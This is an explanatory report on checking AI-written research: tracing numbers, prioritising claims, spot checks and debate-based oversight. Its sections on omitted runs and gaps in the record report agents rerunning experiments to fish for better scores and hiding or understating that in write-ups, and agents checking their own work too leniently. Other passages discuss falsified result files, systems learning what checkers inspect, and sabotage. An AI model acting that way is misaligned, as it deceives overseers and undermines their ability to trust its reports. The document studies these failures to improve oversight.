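| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
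|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| AI verifier | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and AI verifier both accept | 51 | 1 |

Across all 211 numbers, the AI verifier accepted 95% of the traceable ones but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed. The checker accepted 7 of the 53. Requiring both to accept a number removed five of the checker's six false passes in the table without losing any traceable numbers. An AI verifier that could search the files itself might do better, since this one was given only the entries the checker had selected.

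An overseer can therefore rely on a certificate much more than on its absence. In the final test, about 31% of all numbers were unsupported, compared with 43% of those the checker had not certified. A missing certificate is only a weak reason for suspicion, and an overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about most of them. Reviewing them instead would take a lot of work. The papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked contained about 147 eligible numbers each, so at 23% coverage more than 100 per paper would still need another check.

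Counting unverifiable claims together with false ones is misleading here, as it is with VeriScore's "unsupported" label. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four AI research systems, including their own. They checked whether claims matched the cited literature, the code and the experiments, and counted both confirmed mismatches and unverifiable claims as "claim drift". Their counts add up to drift in 54% of the checks on the other three systems and 8% of those on their own, but confirmed mismatches in only 4% and 1%. They also report mismatches and unverifiable claims separately, and warn that a missing record does not establish a mismatch.

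### A second judge

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra judged both its own papers and everyone else's, and its own did best. To see how much the verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude passed 12, including five of those six.

Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by the open models, so favouritism alone cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's preference for its own company's agents. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, mainly towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to establish bias.

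A paper must meet all of about 18 integrity criteria to pass, so false alarms accumulate as they do across the claims in a long report. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria and its errors were independent, it would fail about 30% of faultless papers. The two judges agreed on 81% of individual criteria, and nobody has checked which was right when they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with scientists' criticisms of the papers. That comparison can show whether the judge detects the faults experts see, but not how often it fails a sound paper. The benchmark's 16% pass rate therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

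A judge may also examine too few numbers. GPT-6 Astra rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that it looked mainly at headline figures and that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly.

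Another possibility is that Opus 5.5's files are harder for the checker to match. Part of the difference between agents is probably due to how they label their results, because the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, which would be impossible if it found only a third to a half of the traceable numbers in every agent's papers. The researchers doubt that Opus 5.5's files are harder to match, since the checker had certified about half of the traceable numbers in their samples both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But they had deliberately included extra certified numbers from each paper, which would make those shares look alike.

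### Sound numbers from unsound experiments

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides the auditing of scientific work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. Tracing a number to a result file covers only part of the second task. The hospital's 3% would trace to the log even if the chatbot had already seen the test questions in training. If an overseer cannot judge the design of an experiment, knowing which file a number came from gives them little protection against such mistakes.

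### Runs left out of the report

An agent can also run an experiment many times and report only the best result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

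When the models struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their working transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. After the researchers excluded these gains and allowed for Sol's slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

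Suppose the hospital's retraining method has no effect, and the chatbot's error rate varies randomly between training runs, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of 20 runs will have an error rate of about 3.1% on average. A system that reported only that run would seem to have cut errors by more than a third. The checker would have no reason to reject the figure, because it would come from a real, correctly labelled run.

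An overseer could catch this by counting the runs in the record and asking why the report describes only one. Catching it is harder when the agent chooses among different analyses that each seem reasonable. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. The paper proposes having agents run and log many plausible analyses, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of analysis.

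Asking agents not to select their results is unlikely to be enough. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that advanced agents refused to select results in one setting but did so in up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes a statistical method, selective replay, to detect such selection and correct the results for it.

### Gaps in the record

Counting runs works only if the record includes every run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 83% of AI research systems release their code but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. With the code alone, an outsider cannot tell whether a run produced the reported figure.

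An agent may also leave gaps without noticing. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished. That program used the launcher's list of runs instead of the original plan, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. An overseer could have caught this mistake without understanding the physics, by comparing the runs with a plan saved before the work began. Lee and colleagues inspected the working histories of 64 papers and found that in 58 of them, agents had been too lenient in checking their own work.

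Deliberate falsification would be harder to catch. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker treats the agent's result files as evidence, so if an agent wrote an invented number into a file under a suitable label and then reported it, the checker would probably certify the number. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records that distinguish what a system logged during a run from what it reconstructed later. Such records would make it harder to alter an experiment's history unnoticed, but they would not prevent an agent from logging a false result during the run. For important results, the overseer would need logs from software that the agent cannot alter, or would have to repeat the run.

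## Which claims should be checked first?

Most overseers don't have time to open every source, trace every number and repeat the important runs. Journalists who check political speech have the same problem, so they first ask whether a statement can be checked and whether it matters.

### Choosing claims from political speech

ClaimBuster, an early system for automating this choice, scores each sentence of a speech or debate by how much it is worth checking. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes its training data. The labels came mainly from 101 trained coders, mostly students, who sorted candidates' sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016 into three categories. "I think the Head Start program is a great program" contains no factual claim. "I am a son of a Methodist minister" is factual but counts as unimportant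 under the coders' guidelines, on the assumption that the public does not care whether it is true. "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times" is factual and worth checking. Of all the sentences, 66% contained no factual claim, 10% were factual but unimportant, and 24% were worth checking, so a perfect filter would let journalists skip about three-quarters of a debate.

This test of public interest goes back to a 2015 paper by Hassan and others. In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues argued that importance is too subjective for software to judge. Importance also changes over time. Claims about the European Union, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Working with Full Fact, they built a detector that only identifies sentences containing checkable claims, and fact-checkers judge which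 of those claims are important. Volunteers sorted sentences from British political television into seven categories, including quantities, causes, laws, predictions and personal experience. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of checkable claims it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.83, over 5% better than ClaimBuster's.

Newer detectors use language models. ContextClaim, by Li and colleagues, looks up the people, places and organisations in a sentence on Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, and uses the sentence and summary together to classify the sentence as checkable or not. Its best versions were correct for 79.3% of tweets about COVID-19 and 86.5% of sentences from political speeches. Calling everything checkable would have scored 59% and 64%. Adding the background information made one model 12 percentage points more accurate on the tweets but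 3 points less accurate on the speeches.

Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, wanted models cheap enough to screen a constant stream of news. When a model scores a new sentence, their software finds similar labelled sentences and corrects the score by the model's average error on them. Suppose a model rates a new sentence's check-worthiness at 0.8 out of 1, but gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to three similar sentences that people had labelled not check-worthy. Those three scores were too high by an average of 0.8, so the corrected score is 0. On the 2016 presidential debates, this correction raised the weighted F1 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 0.57 to 0.76. The much larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 without correction. Most of the improvement came from the labelled sentences, since averaging their labels without using the model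 scored 0.71.

### Why the filter saves little on AI answers

A chatbot answers a factual question mostly with factual claims, whereas a politician's speech also contains greetings, promises and slogans. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) annotated 94 ChatGPT answers in *Factcheck-Bench*. Of the 311 sentences, 277 were check-worthy. When the researchers split the answers into claims, 661 of the 678 were factual, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim. A filter that perfectly selected the factual claims would have removed 17 items, or 2.5% of the checkers' work.

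These shares are high partly because the researchers chose answers that were dense with facts and likely to be wrong, and assumed that someone who asks a question wants every factual claim in the answer to be true. A filter would remove more from an answer that gave advice or told a story. But the reports that overseers most need to check are also dense with facts.

Rating the claims by importance did not narrow the list much either. The annotators rated 419 claims as most important, 227 as intermediate and only 32 as less important. Even with software that split the answers into claims and found evidence, an annotator needed 15 to 30 minutes for an answer of 50 to 150 words. At that pace, a report with 200 claims would take roughly 7 to 14 hours. An overseer with time to check only 20 needs a way to rank claims that are nearly all factual.

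### Harm if the claim is wrong

*VetScore* ranks claims in answers to veterinary questions by the harm they could do. A language model assumes that a claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it, then rates the result from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). A claim about a drug dose would rate high and the year of a cited study low. The unverified harm in a passage is

*H* = sum of *w*^2.426 over the unsupported claims

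where *w* is a claim's rating. The exponent makes claims rated 5 account for half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. One unsupported claim rated 5 therefore counts as much as about 50 claims rated 1.

With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, these totals had a rank correlation of 0.74 with totals based on veterinary experts' ratings, compared with 0.67 when the software ignored harm. Weighting by harm did not improve the match when the score was a share of each passage's total potential harm. The experts agreed only moderately about harm, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

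Because a harm rating does not indicate how likely a claim is to be wrong, an overseer could multiply each claim's weight by its chance of being false. A claim about infants' doses with a weight of 50 and a 2% chance of being false would score 1.0, while a claim about a publication date with a weight of 1 and a 30% chance would score 0.3, so the dose claim would be checked first. The next two signals help estimate which claims are likely to be false.

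### The model's own uncertainty

When a language model makes up a detail, it often makes up a different one the next time. Bouchard and colleagues used this to score claims without looking anything up. They asked a model the same question ten more times and measured how strongly each new answer implied each claim in the original answer. If eight answers clearly implied a claim and two did not mention it, the claim would score about 0.8.

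AUC measures how well confidence scores separate true claims from false ones, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The best scoring method reached an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the subject. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct, and dropping the least certain half raised this to about 90%. The scores were better for ranking claims than for estimating the probability that they are true, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance.

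### Disagreement between models

A model that is wrong in the same way every time will look certain, but a different model may find its answer surprising. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and calculate how probable it found each token (a word or part of a word). Their main measure is

surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) × sum of log *p*)

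where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the probability the second model gives each one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the surprise is about 1.2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability. (The correct year is 1941.)

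On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the checker's surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the checked model's own uncertainty. A checker of the same size from a different model family worked as well as a much stronger one on MMLU, but stronger checkers did better on open trivia questions. All the models were small, and the checker was always at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments do not show whether a weaker model's surprise would help oversee a stronger system.

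Letting the second model answer the question itself takes more compute but can work much better. On school mathematics problems, comparing the two models' answers gave an AUC of 0.90, while measuring surprise gave 0.62.

### Dropping claims below a threshold

Software can also remove every claim that scores below a threshold. Conformal methods use already checked answers to set the threshold so that a chosen share of new answers should contain no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested a conformal method on systems that search several times before answering, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their method gave a claim a high score if it closely resembled a retrieved document that also resembled the question.

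For each checked answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that leaves no unsupported claims. It then picks one of these thresholds using the rule that Goo and colleagues used for flagging citations. With 30 checked answers and a target of 95%, the rule gives 31 × 0.95, or 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The software therefore uses the strictest of the 30 thresholds, so one difficult answer can determine how many claims the software removes from every later answer.

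Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With filtering at the 95% target, 96% to 97% were, but only 4% to 31% of the claims remained. Filtering left many answers empty, and these counted as fully supported. When GPT-4o mini answered real search queries, filtering emptied 90% of the answers, and only 72% of the rest were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh used just 60 questions from each collection and had the same model write the answers and judge the claims.

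Their score also measures resemblance, which is a poor guide to truth. The false claim that Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1912 resembles a page about her almost as closely as the correct claim does. The 95% guarantee has the same limit as Goo and colleagues', so an overseer would have to check a new set of answers when the AI system or its task changed.

Removing a claim can be dangerous too, if the claim is a true warning that scored badly. An overseer could instead keep the whole report and start by checking the claims the software would have removed.

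### What random spot checks can find

Suppose an overseer picks 20 of a report's 200 claims at random and judges each one correctly. If two of the 200 claims are false, the chance of missing both is

(180/200) × (179/199) = 0.81

The overseer therefore finds at least one false claim 19% of the time. If 20 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 89%. With two false claims, the overseer would have to check 137 of the 200 for a 90% chance of finding either. (This arithmetic is for separate claims. Repeated random checks on a single claim, such as a long proof, are a different problem.)

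Spot checks are much better for estimating how common errors are. Twenty checks on one report give only a rough estimate, but 20 on each of 50 such reports make 1,000 checks. If 10% of the claims in those reports are false, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points. Estimates like this would help a hospital choose between two AI systems. But if the hospital is about to act on one report whose only false claim is about infants' doses, 20 random checks will miss that claim nine times in ten.

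### Ranked checks and random ones

Ranking claims well lets a checker find many more errors for the same effort. About 28 of every 100 claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were false. Someone who checked the less certain 50 would find about 23 of those errors, compared with 14 for someone who checked 50 at random.

This advantage disappears when the system is confidently wrong. If a model has learned the wrong date for Curie's chemistry prize, all ten new answers may repeat it, which would put the claim at the bottom of the list. An overseer who checks only the top of the list will miss it, while a random sample of one claim in ten has a 10% chance of including it.

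Ranking claims with a second model fails when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5 7B checked trivia answers from Mistral 7B, which is about as accurate, Qwen's surprise at the answers detected errors with an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.85 on the same questions, so neither signal is always better.

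An AI system may also learn what its overseers check. Suppose its developers penalise it for every error that checkers find, and the checkers always start with claims about doses. Training will make the system more careful about doses but do little to discourage errors elsewhere. If the checkers rank claims by uncertainty, training may teach the system to repeat doubtful claims consistently. Random checks are harder to exploit because every claim has the same chance of being checked.

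An overseer can combine ranking with random sampling. Suppose 15 of the 20 checks go to the highest-ranked claims and five to a random sample of the other 185. If the ranking has failed and the report's two false claims are both among the 185, the random checks have only about a 5% chance of finding at least one. Over 100 such reports, that chance rises above 99%. The overseer could learn from any errors found this way that the ranking was unreliable, although probably too late to help with the first few reports.

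### How far human attention stretches

People are already giving each piece of work less attention as AI systems produce more of it. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with traces of AI use and to 46% for other code. A drop of roughly this size would occur if the number of comments stayed about the same while the amount of code tripled.

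Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes got the least attention. By the end of the period, people had reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from these accounts, compared with about 80% of ordinary changes without signs of AI use. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run automation with no AI. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

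Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would select a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the developer would have to pause the release of anything that depended on it until they could. No leading AI developer has yet tried this.

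The table shows how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. The chance of finding one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the share of the work that would fail and *n* is the number of audits. This is the same formula as for false alarms in a long report, with *f* redefined. The first three rows are the researchers' figures, and the last follows from the formula.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
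|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

These numbers barely depend on the total amount of work. Ninety audits are about as likely to reveal a 5% failure rate among a million pieces of work as among ten thousand, so a small team can monitor overall quality even as output grows rapidly. But the chance of catching any particular failure shrinks with that growth. In the busiest quarter of the study, developers merged about 162,000 code changes. If auditors had picked 90 at random, each change would have had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being picked.

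To catch rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as a large change that drew few review comments or a long AI session in which nobody questioned the output. They recommend still choosing some audits at random and reporting those results separately, because the failure rate among suspicious cases does not show the overall rate. They have not tested how well the warning signs predict failed audits, and they caution that normal review activity does not prove that anyone understood the work.

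## Does decomposition work on long arguments?

A biography is mostly a list of independent facts. If one claim out of 50 is false, the other 49 are still useful, and a factual precision of 98% describes the text fairly well. In an argument, the claims support a conclusion, often jointly, so one false claim can leave the conclusion unsupported even though the argument still scores 98%.

Suppose the hospital's AI system argues that the new method is safe to deploy. It makes four claims: the test questions resemble the ones nurses ask, the chatbot gets 3% of the test questions wrong, nurses notice most wrong doses in time, and the remaining errors are fewer than the hospital has now. If the test questions don't resemble real ones, the argument fails even if the other three claims are true. It can also fail when all four are true, for example if the errors that nurses miss are fewer but far more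 dangerous than the current ones.

The more steps an argument depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose an argument needs every step, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent. An argument with 50 steps then has a 61% chance of being sound, and one with 200 steps has a 13% chance. A single error matters less when the argument doesn't depend on every step. If 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works, one bad study hardly affects the conclusion.

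### One step per person

In 2020, researchers at Ought tested whether people could judge an argument if each person saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, whether the claim was true or false. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

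The participants saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. One person might estimate how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it, and another how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The researchers prepared each argument at three depths. Depth 0 was the claim alone, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 put subclaims between the quotations and the main claim, for an average of about four steps.

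| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers saw the results before choosing the best way to combine the estimates at each depth. Without evidence, participants were guessing. Quotations helped, but the experiment was too small to show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

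The result at depth 2 also depended on a strict rule that rejected a claim if roughly the lowest estimate for any step was below 23%. When the researchers used the median estimate and a threshold of 75% instead, the procedure accepted six true claims and four false ones. The choice of rule mattered so much because people gave very different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for claims the expert had written to be false.

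To study the mistakes, the researchers used a more moderate rule, which accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. For eight of the nine accepted false claims, participants had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, so the mistake was in the step from the subclaims to the main claim. The second expert could not point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations.

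Some true claims failed because a reviewer had conveyed an opinion over two paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed in eight of the 12 cases. Wrong rejections would accumulate as arguments get longer, as they do across the claims in a long report. If errors were independent and occurred at the rate in this experiment, only about 4% of sound 20-step arguments would pass.

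### Letting an opponent choose the step

A very large argument has too many steps to judge each one this way. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. With recursive decomposition, the debaters split a claim into parts, choose one part to dispute, and repeat this with the disputed part until the judge can settle the dispute directly. If every claim splits into ten parts and the debate goes down four levels, the full argument has 10,000 parts at the lowest level, but the judge examines only one of them.

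*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the value by tracing the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up the version.

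Experiments with debate have mostly used much shorter arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a discussion with a single AI system arguing for one answer did not help. When several people judged together and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy reached 65.3%.

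Guessing would have given 50%, so individual judges were often wrong even after a debate. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These experiments show that an opponent's objections can help with a short question, but not that an opponent can find the one bad step in a long argument.

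### An error that nobody can locate

Debates between people exposed a serious weakness in the recursive method. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics questions in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to prevent several tricks. For example, dishonest debaters had sometimes made only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so the new rules let an opponent dispute the step from the claims to the answer. But dishonest debaters could still produce obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments where everyone taking part knows there is an error but nobody can feasibly find it.

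To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false premises to make the wrong answer follow, and neither side knows which premises are false.

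Someone can know that there is an error without being able to find it. In arithmetic, for example, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by an odd prime *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run tests of this kind on numbers with hundreds of digits, but for many of these numbers, nobody has published a practical way to find the factors.

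Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. If all 1,000 claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one claim is false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor. Since at most two ranges contain a factor, a claim chosen at random has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being false.

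The dishonest debater can also insist that an honest proof has an error without saying where. In both cases, the judge has a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain why errors are hard to find in a list of ranges but much easier in the proof that the test works. They found no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments. Honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

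Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

A debater could instead write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check, so that an honest opponent can always point to the wrong one. But the full argument can be very long. If it has 1,000 steps and each needs another 1,000 to explain, the full version has a million. A recursive debate would require writing out only 2,000, but it would bring back the problem of choosing which step to expand. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a possible remedy, in which the opponent gives the first debater a similar problem with a planted solution. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask for the factors.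 If the first debater cannot find them, its claims to know that whole ranges contain no factors are not credible. This remedy works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### Betting on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, no longer requires the opponent to find the error. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, states how likely it thinks each part of the argument is to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

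1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts and bets that the estimator's probability for the claim is too high or too low.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim, the prover wins or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on which way it bet.
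4. The prover picks a part where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and the two repeat the process on that part with higher stakes.
5. When a part is simple enough, a human judges it, and that judgement settles the last bet.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts that must all be true. One part is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is false and that each part has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent, since one error is enough to defeat the claim. The prover picks a part and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and the prover wins 0.1 points, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. Ignoring the scale of the stakes, the average gain is

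0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average, so the prover has no incentive to hide the error, even though the estimator never finds it.

The difficulty is that a dishonest estimator could treat a true claim in the same way. If a sound argument needs all of its 1,000 parts, the estimator can call the conclusion false while giving each part a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest prover could then win only 0.001 points by betting on any one part. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

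chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. An argument that needs all of its *n* parts has a ρ of *n*. If the conclusion is that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 do, then 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. An estimator that denied the conclusion would have to give at least some of the 60 a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, and an honest prover could win much more by betting against those estimates.

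Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with *d* levels. An honest prover that has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. For any other prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small number that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore earn little more than 70% of the reward guaranteed to the honest one. This limit applies even to unstable arguments. If the prover has only an unstable argument for a true answer, however, the method may reject it.

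### What the proof leaves open

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it does not assure an overseer that a particular answer is right. The estimator's computation also grows roughly eightfold with each additional part in a split, which limits the proof to splits with few parts. More importantly, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to obtain one. It constructs the estimator from the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The work is also an example of how one bad step can undermine a long argument, because the original main theorem depended on a faulty definition of stability, which three of its authors later corrected.

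In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as provers and estimators on questions about long passages. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what training can teach. But the models had only one to eight billion parameters, and the prover in the main run had at most 20 updates, so the failure is weak evidence about larger systems. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments.

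Training with other forms of debate has produced better results. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, debate made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in this case does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Before relying on debate training, the developer would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the system stays honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

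The safety case fails if any of these claims is false. It also assumes that the system does not deliberately avoid winning strategies during training, that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments, and that human judgements are reliable enough. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They suggest combining such an argument with independent evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings, so that the conclusion depends less on any one claim.

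### Choosing parts by their weight

An opponent can also look for errors by picking parts of a claim at random, if it uses the right probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the first debater splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the split is more sensitive than the rules allow, the opponent can show this and win immediately. Otherwise, the opponent gives each part a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights that make the total for all the parts as small as possible, and this total is ρ. The opponent then picks a part with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, and the debate continues on that part.

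In the drug example, each of the 60 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/15, for a total of 4. If the conclusion is false, at least 15 of those studies do not support it, so an opponent who picks a study at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of them. The opponent needs to know how the conclusion depends on the studies, but not which ones are bad. If an argument needs all of its *n* parts, each part has a weight of 1, and if only one is false, the chance of picking it is 1/*n*.

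A debate over *d* levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim split into 90 parts, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 729,000 judgements. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can need substantially fewer judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box. An argument in which every step is essential therefore still takes about as many judgements to check as before.

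The protocol requires that an honest first debater know the answer to every part and that the judge be right about the last one. Everyone must also agree on a correct rule for combining the parts. If the rule is to accept what most published studies found, the protocol will not reveal that all the studies tested adults when the question was about infants.

### Rewinding the AI system

All these debates rely on one of the two AI systems playing honestly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, 2026) removes this assumption for some computations, but its method gives the overseer more work than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by using the overseer's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later.

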